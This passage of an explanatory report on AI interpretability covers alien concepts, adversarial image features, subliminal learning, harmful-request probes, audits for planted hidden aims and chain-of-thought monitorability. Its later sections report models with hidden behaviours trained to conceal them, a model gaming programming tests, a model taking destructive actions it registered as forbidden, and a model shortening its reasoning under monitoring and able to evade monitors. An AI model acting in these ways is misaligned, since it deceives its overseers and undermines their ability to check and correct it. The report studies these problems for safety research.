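Suppose a feature of a language model is active on 50,000 kinds of sentence that appear to have nothing in common. Researchers could list them all, and a reader could look up whether the feature will be active on any listed kind. But the list isn't a comprehensible explanation, because the reader still couldn't say what to expect from a sentence that wasn't on it. If such lists counted as comprehensible explanations, no feature would ever count as alien, since a finite network has a finite number of possible inputs and a long enough list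 could in principle describe any of its features.

How long the concepts take to learn also matters. A scientist who wanted to use one of a model's concepts in a theory might find it worth a month of study. But if the model had a million concepts that each took a month, one person would need more than 83,000 years to learn them all. So even if people could eventually learn any one of a model's concepts, they might not be able to learn enough of them, soon enough, to explain what the model does. People who want to find faults in a model before they release it would need that explanation by then.

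### More distinctions than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci and colleagues take the opposite view, suggesting that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Their argument relies on the difference, mentioned earlier, between identifying a representation (locating it and measuring its effects) and interpreting it (saying what it represents).

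The paper describes a hypothetical feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that does not resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might label the feature "an expectation that turns out wrong", but the model might be tracking something more precise that this label only roughly approximates. All of the paper's examples are invented, and it does not report finding a xeno-representation in a real model.

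It does give a mathematical argument that possible distinctions outnumber descriptions. Take a network's internal state to be its list of activations at some point in the calculation. A property divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. A description is a finite string of symbols, so one can arrange all descriptions in a sequence *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on. If there are infinitely many states, one can also pick out a sequence of different states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. Now define a property *P* by the rule

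*s*ₙ has *P* exactly when *d*ₙ does not apply to *s*ₙ.

*P* differs from the first description on *s*₁, from the second on *s*₂, and from each later description on the corresponding state. So no description in the sequence picks out *P*, even though the sequence contains every description. This argument is a version of a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor.

Real networks store numbers to a limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and listing the states that have a property is enough to describe it. The argument is then about how long the descriptions must be. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, so fewer than one property in 16 million can have a description that short.

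This calculation doesn't show that trained networks use distinctions people can't describe, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that the question is empirical. It also applies to ten light switches, which have 1,024 settings and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, but nobody thinks the switches contain concepts that people lack. Almost all the properties the calculation counts are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in what the network does.

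A more direct objection is that a network computes its features from its input using a finite program and finitely many weights of limited precision. The program and weights, together with the rule for reading off a feature, are a finite description of that feature, so no such network can compute a property that has no finite description. Counting the possible properties doesn't show whether a network's features have short descriptions in terms people understand, which is the question that matters.

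Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument. They argue that even if many other concepts are possible, interpretability keeps finding familiar ones because of how researchers search. Researchers usually choose a human concept first, such as refusal or sentiment, then label examples of it and look for activations that match. Even when they start without labels, they tend to judge a feature by whether someone can name it. This kind of search would find mostly familiar concepts in almost any network.

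This is a good reason not to infer that alien concepts are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. Pierucci and colleagues propose that one sign of a xeno-representation is that attempts to label it give weak or unstable results. But labels can also fail because researchers haven't yet found the right way to look, as happened at first with the networks that learned modular multiplication.

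### Image patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence that networks use unfamiliar features comes from image classifiers. Researchers had found that they could make a network call a dog a cat by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes alter patterns that do help to predict the label. Many people had regarded such altered images, called adversarial examples, as a malfunction.

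They define a feature as a function *f* that gives each image *x* a number. Suppose there are two labels, written *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and *f* averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

which means that *f* tends to be positive for images with one label and negative for images with the other. It is robust if this remains true after someone makes the most damaging small change *δ* to each image:

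E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

A feature that is useful but not robust helps a network classify ordinary photographs, although a change too small to see can make the feature indicate a wrong answer.

To test whether such features exist, the team slightly altered each image in a training set so that a trained network misclassified it, then labelled the image with the network's answer. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. The team then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

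On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the new network classified 63.3% of images correctly when the team picked the false labels at random. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original images got 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the new network got 87.9% and one trained on the original images got 96.6%.

Gabriel Goh found that a small part of this success could come from visible features, because the alterations might affect those slightly too. A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by giving every dog the label "cat" and every other category its own fixed false label. A network that relied on visible features would have learned to call dogs cats, and would have failed on ordinary photographs. Networks trained this way were still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified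 ImageNet, so they must have learned something from the invisible alterations that also occurs in real photographs.

Later work narrowed the claim to some adversarial examples, since others exploit faults rather than real patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves noted that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in one set of weights.

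The real patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that are accidents of a dataset from small patterns that seem meaningless alone but are linked to visible features. For example, a faint arrangement of pixels might accompany the texture of fur. Someone who saw only the altered pixels would take them for noise, but would have a partial explanation after learning of the link to fur.

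*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) gives two possible reasons why people don't recognise these features. Human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or people may be unable to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. In the first case, people needn't lack a concept. They can't see ultraviolet light either, but they understand what it is and detect it with instruments. Similarly, a researcher could measure a faint pattern and find that it goes with fur. Only the second case would come close to an alien concept, and the experiments with mislabelled photographs don't distinguish between the two.

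Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such features, people can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the model. This is convincing for explanations that point to visible parts of a photograph, such as ears and tails, but too strong for explanations in general, because it assumes that people can never give meaning to a pattern they can't see.

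### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, then trained another copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls as well.

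A liking for owls is a trait people already know, though nobody who read the numbers would have found owls in them. The way the numbers carry the trait is new, but researchers have begun to explain it, so the result does not show that the models share a language of their own.

One proposal was that some words and numbers are entangled in the model, so that making it more likely to write one also makes it more likely to write the other. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives the example of "owl" and "087", where showing the model "087" can make it favour owls. Other researchers found that the effect still occurred when they trained the student only on numbers that weren't entangled. They traced most of it to the few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

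Blank and colleagues instead compared a model's average activations under the instruction "You love cats" with those under a neutral instruction, much as Anthropic's researchers had done to find a pattern for "this is a test". The difference is a direction that represents the instruction's effect. When they added this direction to a teacher model without the instruction and had it write numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired the preference for cats. When they kept the instruction but removed the direction from the teacher's activations, nearly all of the effect on the students disappeared.

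Training had also shifted the student's activations in much the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference. This suggests how a student can acquire a preference for cats by training on numbers. The direction affects everything the teacher writes, including, very slightly, which numbers it chooses. A student with the same internal organisation can imitate those choices by shifting its own activations the same way, which also affects its answers about animals.

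Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one set-up, a student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training.

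Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found the effect in a small model when they trained all of its weights. They also found a much weaker effect between models that had different random starting weights or different designs. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than every student in the comparison group, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models had different random starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, those figures were 19% and less than one point.

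Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal comes from a pattern anyone could describe. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In three versions of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, these random sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In larger models from another family, OLMo, they produced only 5% to 36%. Much of the apparently hidden signal in the Pythia models therefore came from some numbers appearing more often than others.

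The transmitted preferences also follow similarities that people recognise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour often increased the student's preference for related ones. The results formed clear clusters of similar colours.

All these experiments began with a preference that someone could name, so they could not have revealed one that people have no concept for. In a further test that comes closer, Blank and colleagues added random directions, which corresponded to no trait, to the teacher's activations. Students trained on the teacher's outputs learned those directions too. A model can therefore learn an internal change with no human meaning from data that looks harmless. But the researchers chose these directions, so the test doesn't show that models develop such directions on their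 own and use them.

### What autoencoders and words leave out

Sparse autoencoders don't fully reproduce a network's activations, and the part they miss might contain concepts that people lack. But Google DeepMind observed that larger autoencoders find more concepts in that part, so at least some of it may be ordinary concepts that the smaller ones missed.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the error, which is the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A linear formula could predict about half of the error itself, and more than 90% of its size, from the original activation alone. The unpredicted part seemed to contain fewer features that a larger autoencoder might still learn than the predicted part did, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. Leaving it out also harmed the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its share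 of the error.

The unexplained part therefore includes more than concepts nobody has named yet, but people may still be able to understand it. A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations are sums of a few separate directions, but models also store information in other shapes. Pierucci and colleagues mention work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A sparse autoencoder may describe that circle badly, even though everyone knows that the days repeat in a cycle. The error measures how well the tool's assumptions fit the network, not whether people could understand what the network represents.

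In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues approached the question through language. They used their method, the Jacobian Lens, to look for patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. They call the set of these patterns J-space. Pierucci and colleagues describe it as a specific part of the model's internal activity, containing the representations that can affect what the model reports.

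The boundary of J-space doesn't separate human concepts from alien ones. A model may track how deeply its brackets are nested without being about to write the word "depth", yet people easily understand nesting. People also do many things they can't put into words while doing them, such as keeping their balance, but physiologists can still explain how they do it. Conversely, a pattern that makes the word "danger" more likely may represent something that the word only partly captures.

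Descriptions of activations from natural language autoencoders also leave part of each activation unreconstructed, so they have the same limitation as evidence. A description may lack something because the model's report omits it, because the method is imperfect, or because no words could express it. Only in the last case would the missing part be a xeno-representation, and neither method can yet distinguish that case from the other two.

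### Teaching people a network's concepts

People can also try to learn the concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it may use concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for such concepts. They kept the ones that another network could learn from example positions and that seemed uncommon in human play. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

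This is the most direct evidence that people can acquire concepts from a network, but it is limited. Only four players took part, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from AlphaZero's concepts and how much from practice. The researchers had also discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, which probably removed some of the hardest. Grandmasters have spent most of their lives on chess, so their success is weak evidence of what other people could learn, or of what anyone could learn in fields where nobody has comparable experience.

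The grandmasters learned from examples, without definitions. People learn many concepts this way, including colours and flavours that they could never have worked out from a description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts as those that people can't translate into human terms, but people may be able to learn a concept without translating it into terms they already have. The concept would then no longer be alien, because people would have added it to their own. Someone who has learned a concept this way may still be unable to state it precisely, which would make it harder for others to check.

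Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make another proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), arguing that people and models need new words for concepts that only one side has. They add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

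Length and variety are human concepts, so these demonstrations show people teaching a word to a model. Teaching people a model's concept is harder. Researchers could name any direction in a model's activations, but the name would only identify it. People would have the concept once they had seen enough examples to predict new ones. If volunteers learned to predict when a feature would be active, that would be good evidence that the feature wasn't alien. If they failed, researchers would still have to find out whether better examples would have helped.

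### Whether models converge on shared representations

One reason for optimism is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as models become more capable, they approach a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this might happen because successful models all approach the real structure of whatever produced their data. If human concepts also reflect that structure, the models' concepts should become more like people's.

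Gröger, Wen and Brbić dispute the broadest version of the hypothesis. Pierucci and colleagues report that when Gröger and colleagues adjusted the usual similarity measures for model size, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker. The models still matched in which items they placed close together. For example, two models might both place "dog" near "wolf" and "fox", but differ in how far they place animals from vehicles. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Preferences also pass much more weakly from teacher to student when the two models started from different random weights, which suggests that many details differ between models.

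Even complete convergence between models wouldn't make their shared representation understandable to people. Two models could settle on the same distinction because it helps both of them predict their data, even if no person had ever thought of it. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues used one image classifier to make a set of altered images, then trained five types of network on them. The types that learned most from these images were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often. This suggests that different networks rely on some of the same patterns invisible to people.

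A more favourable proposal is that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain. If so, it would make sense for researchers translating a model's features to start with the shared ones. But a feature can match brain activity without matching a concept the person can use, because the visual system responds to many details of a picture that the viewer never notices and couldn't describe.

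Convergence on shared concepts would also save people work. Someone who spent a month learning to recognise an unfamiliar concept in one model could look for it in the next, instead of having to start again with a new set of concepts.

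## What an accurate account of the mechanism changes in practice

Even an account that uses only familiar concepts needs to have a practical use. Gao expects full accounts of networks to expose hidden faults, and Google DeepMind's team expects partial ones to be enough for much of safety work. Researchers can check such claims by giving some investigators information about a model's internals, withholding it from others and comparing how well the two groups do. The results have mostly disappointed the people who built the tools that supply this information, though those tools seldom describe a whole mechanism.

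### Detecting harmful requests

A company that runs a chatbot may want to detect requests for help with causing harm. One method that takes little compute is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in one of the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total passes a cut-off. People fit the weights to requests they have already labelled harmful or harmless. The probe's output includes no reasons, and its thousands of weights mean nothing to a reader.

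In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with detectors built from the readable features of a sparse autoencoder. They expected the sparse autoencoder detectors to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained both kinds on 4,046 requests to the model Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test included harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and innocent ones that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in an alarming text.

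On the score used in the pneumonia study, where 1 is perfect, the linear probe reached about 0.999 on unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the requests it was trained on. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, when the team had expected it to do better. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than the first probe. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the model's information about harmful intent.

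Reading the features still helped the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two groups responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could score well by relying on punctuation. The team removed this and similar flaws before the comparison. A probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut, and nobody would have seen it in the weights. Reading the features may therefore have contributed to the probe's success on unfamiliar requests, even though the probe beat the feature-based method.

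*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) weakens even this point, because in its experiments simpler methods found similar flaws. Autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Smith and colleagues mention a more favourable result from an experiment on biology-related misuse, where autoencoder features had a slight advantage over probes.

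This task therefore doesn't require knowing how Gemma recognises harmful intent. But the method that did worse didn't describe that mechanism either. It described only what the model represents at one point in its computation, so the result is evidence against that method and only weak evidence against the value of knowing the mechanism.

### Predicting what a model will do

When explaining a short animation script, the model Gemma 3 27B gave the range of the command randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The command actually picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When researchers renamed the command's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. This is consistent with Gemma relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

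In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such cases, mostly from real conversations, and used them to test tools that read activations. An AI agent, in most runs Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour substantially. The researchers had already tried every change, so they knew the answers. Some agents could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

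None of the tools had a detectable effect on the agent's score, which changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 across 1,294 cases with Gemma. The agent responded to the tools' reports, but the cases where this improved its answer were offset by cases where it learned nothing relevant or went wrong. The reports nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. For changes that affected the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's reports described that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

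This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that explanations must match the computation. The agent needed to know which piece of information influenced which output, but the tools show only what information is present. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to recover the connection from weights or circuits, although better tools might also find it in the activations. OpenAI's researchers could predict failures from the whole circuit for nested lists, but they had trained the network to be easy to trace.

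Karvonen and colleagues also looked at the case of the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian. They described this behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. The original investigators got the idea from descriptions of activations, but they might have thought of it anyway. Finding out which guess is right is often harder than coming up with guesses, and the tools did not help with that.

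The test covers only questions that an experiment can answer, so nobody needs a tool for them in practice. It excluded interventions because an agent that could change the prompt would just run the experiment. People most need evidence from a model's internals when no such experiment exists, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the checkable questions as a bad sign for the uncheckable ones, which seems fair, though it isn't proof.

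### Correcting a stored fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that correcting a wrong fact in a language model should start with finding where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J had got right.

They located facts by a method called causal tracing. For example, after "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then put back the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

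tracing effect = (*p*(restored) − *p*(noisy)) / (*p*(original) − *p*(noisy)).

If the probability returns to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Next, the team used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. In layer 6, which ROME's designers recommend for editing GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (the correlation was −0.13). In most other layers, tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

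These percentages need some care because edits scored above 96% on average in every layer the team tried except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, so there was little left for tracing to explain. But the high scores also matter in themselves, because they mean that researchers could overwrite a fact in almost any layer. Information passes through many layers on its way to the output, so an edit can change a fact in a different layer from the one where it is stored.

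The team then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the prompt. The tracing effect was now somewhat related to editing success, but editors still did better if they ignored it and always chose an early or middle layer.

A successful edit is poor evidence that a fact was stored where the edit was made, although researchers have often used edits to confirm such claims. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a case in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as retraining the whole model.

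Other work suggests that it helps to know what a component does, not only that it matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues removed facts from models by editing the components that earlier research on recall had identified as looking up facts about a subject. These edits held up better when a question came in a different format than edits to components chosen only for their effect on the output, and the removed facts were harder to restore by further training.

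These findings fit the argument that knowing a model's mechanism matters most outside the tested range. People can change a model's answer to one question with little knowledge of how the model works. They have more reason to find out which components retrieve the fact if they want the correction to survive rewording and retraining.

### Searching for a hidden aim

An auditor has a harder task than an editor, because nobody has told the auditor what is wrong with the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

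Knowledge of the mechanism should not get all the credit for the difference, because training data can contain a description of the fault that a team can find with an ordinary text search. No team had the weights without the data, so the exercise cannot show how the teams would have done with the weights alone. The test of natural language autoencoders described earlier comes closer to answering this, since agents without the training data sometimes identified a planted aim from descriptions of activations. Information from inside a model can therefore be enough, but the test does not show that it usually is.

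Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to disclose its behaviour. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each tool.

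An agent that could only chat with the model found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, and some of the continuations revealed the behaviour. Tools that used activations helped less, and their performance depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confessing, agents with these tools did between three and four percentage points worse than agents without them.

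Some individual cases were more encouraging. One set of models was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when conversations turned to specific laws. The chatting agent found this in one of 16 runs. When a sparse autoencoder showed it features about regulation and criticism of governments, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with two tools that used no internals, so the same clue was available without access to the models' internals.

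The agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They could see a feature connected with the fault without knowing what the model did with it. A fuller account of the mechanism would explain that, although a better investigator might also have guessed it.

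Success in these exercises may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. The narrow training used to plant a fault leaves unusual traces in a model's activations, which an auditor can find by looking for concepts that nothing in the prompt explains. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the same kinds of tool helped with planted behaviours but not with the natural ones in their own study. In the randomNum case, for instance, the cause was the word "max", which was visible in the prompt.

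### What developers' reports gained from internal evidence

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes its abilities and risks. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards include evidence from the model's internals as well as its behaviour. According to the card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

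A model that deletes a file because it doesn't realise the file is important needs different training from one that registers the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead. Behaviour alone would not have established which of these was happening. The internal evidence therefore affects what developers should try next, although it may be only a correlation.

Anthropic weakened the internal pattern for "this is a test" in Claude Opus 4.6, as it had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the findings quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, the model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while most other results hardly changed. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be less careful with real users than in tests. Or the pattern may be one of the ways the model detects suspicious requests, including those from real users,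 in which case weakening it damages a safeguard.

These readings differ only about the mechanism, but they have opposite implications for releasing the model. An approximate account was enough to identify a possible problem but not to interpret it. The intervention also reduced the model's mentions of being tested more than its unspoken recognition of tests, so part of the effect may have been on what the model reported.

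*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related complaint about a later card. It argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that the AI systems doing the evaluation mostly come from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers mostly hedge the internal evidence in these cards because they have nothing to check it against.

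In the system cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6, evidence from inside the models gave reasons to trust good test results less. No one has yet found a strong reason in such evidence to increase that trust, which would require ruling out faults throughout the model. That takes a far more complete account of the mechanism than finding one worrying pattern does.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

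Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer will look at its written reasoning, called its chain of thought, which is easy to read. This text is more likely to explain the answer than an account the model gives afterwards, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's false report of how it added two numbers, because the model writes it before the answer and takes it in as input, so it can be part of the computation. But the model does a lot of arithmetic between one written word and the next, and it doesn't have to write down everything that influences the answer.

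In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option and a correct answer apparently left by mistake in the question's formatting. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training that rewarded right answers raised these rates at first, but they levelled off well short of full disclosure.

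The low rates are good evidence that written reasoning can leave out a decisive cause, but the rate may differ on other tasks. A model can pick option B because of a hint without writing anything down, whereas it may be unable to finish a long calculation or plan without notes. Reasoning that never mentions the professor also isn't necessarily false, since it may list real considerations that would have mattered without the hint.

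Models don't appear to have special access to their own workings that would correct such omissions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, including on new kinds of prompt, such as those with hints. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the original model's behaviour just as well, so the models seem to have learned about themselves from the training data, as an outsider would. Other researchers have found signs of special access in tests with hints, so the question is still open.

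Written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful for oversight. If a model plans something harmful over many steps and usually writes the plan down, a person or a second model can notice it. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that this is possible. A model can become less monitorable without writing anything false, for instance if its written reasoning gets shorter.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one evaluation, Astra's reasoning became disproportionately shorter when researchers merely mentioned that someone was monitoring it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial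 conditions. It also says that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. But The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring written reasoning is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now". The results from AuditBench and from Karvonen and colleagues support him, since the obvious substitutes are tools that read activations, and none of them is reliable enough.

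Changes in model design could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes a word. The safety experts Fortune consulted were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent it sets. They fear that if other companies take the technique further, models may end up doing all their reasoning in a form people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

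Written reasoning is the most useful explanation overseers have, but it is incomplete, and developers may reverse the design choices that make it useful. If they did, an account of the mechanism would become more useful, because a model can't reason without activations and weights.

### What the law asks for

Someone affected by an automated decision has different needs from an engineer. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a case in Austria where a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was too low. The phone company relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided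 this information, and another asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice.

The Court answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation must also address the individual case, and it may include how different personal data would have changed the result.

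The Court's standard combines two requirements that researchers usually treat separately. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible story is not enough, nor is a surrogate model that reaches the same score by other means. It must also be "intelligible", which excludes a list of the network's weights, however faithful. In this report's terms, the Court requires a comprehensible explanation with explanatory faithfulness, at whatever level of detail counts as the procedure and its principles.

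The EU's AI Act contains a similar right. Under Article 86, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the right's starting date, but lawmakers have since postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

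A company might also refuse to explain a decision because its method is a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the law requires an explanation of the method, not disclosure of the algorithm. If the explanation itself would reveal a secret, the Court's procedure is that the company can submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. This procedure doesn't help a company that has no explanation to submit, which is a separate problem.

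Such a company can still make some true and simple statements. The lender in the LIME example, whose network sets one limit for income and another for debt, can tell the rejected applicant that another £1,000 of income would have changed the decision. The lender can verify this without knowing the mechanism, by running the network again with one number changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their prompts. But the same statement would also be true of a network that ignored debt, so the applicant learns how to get a loan without learning which procedure the lender applied.

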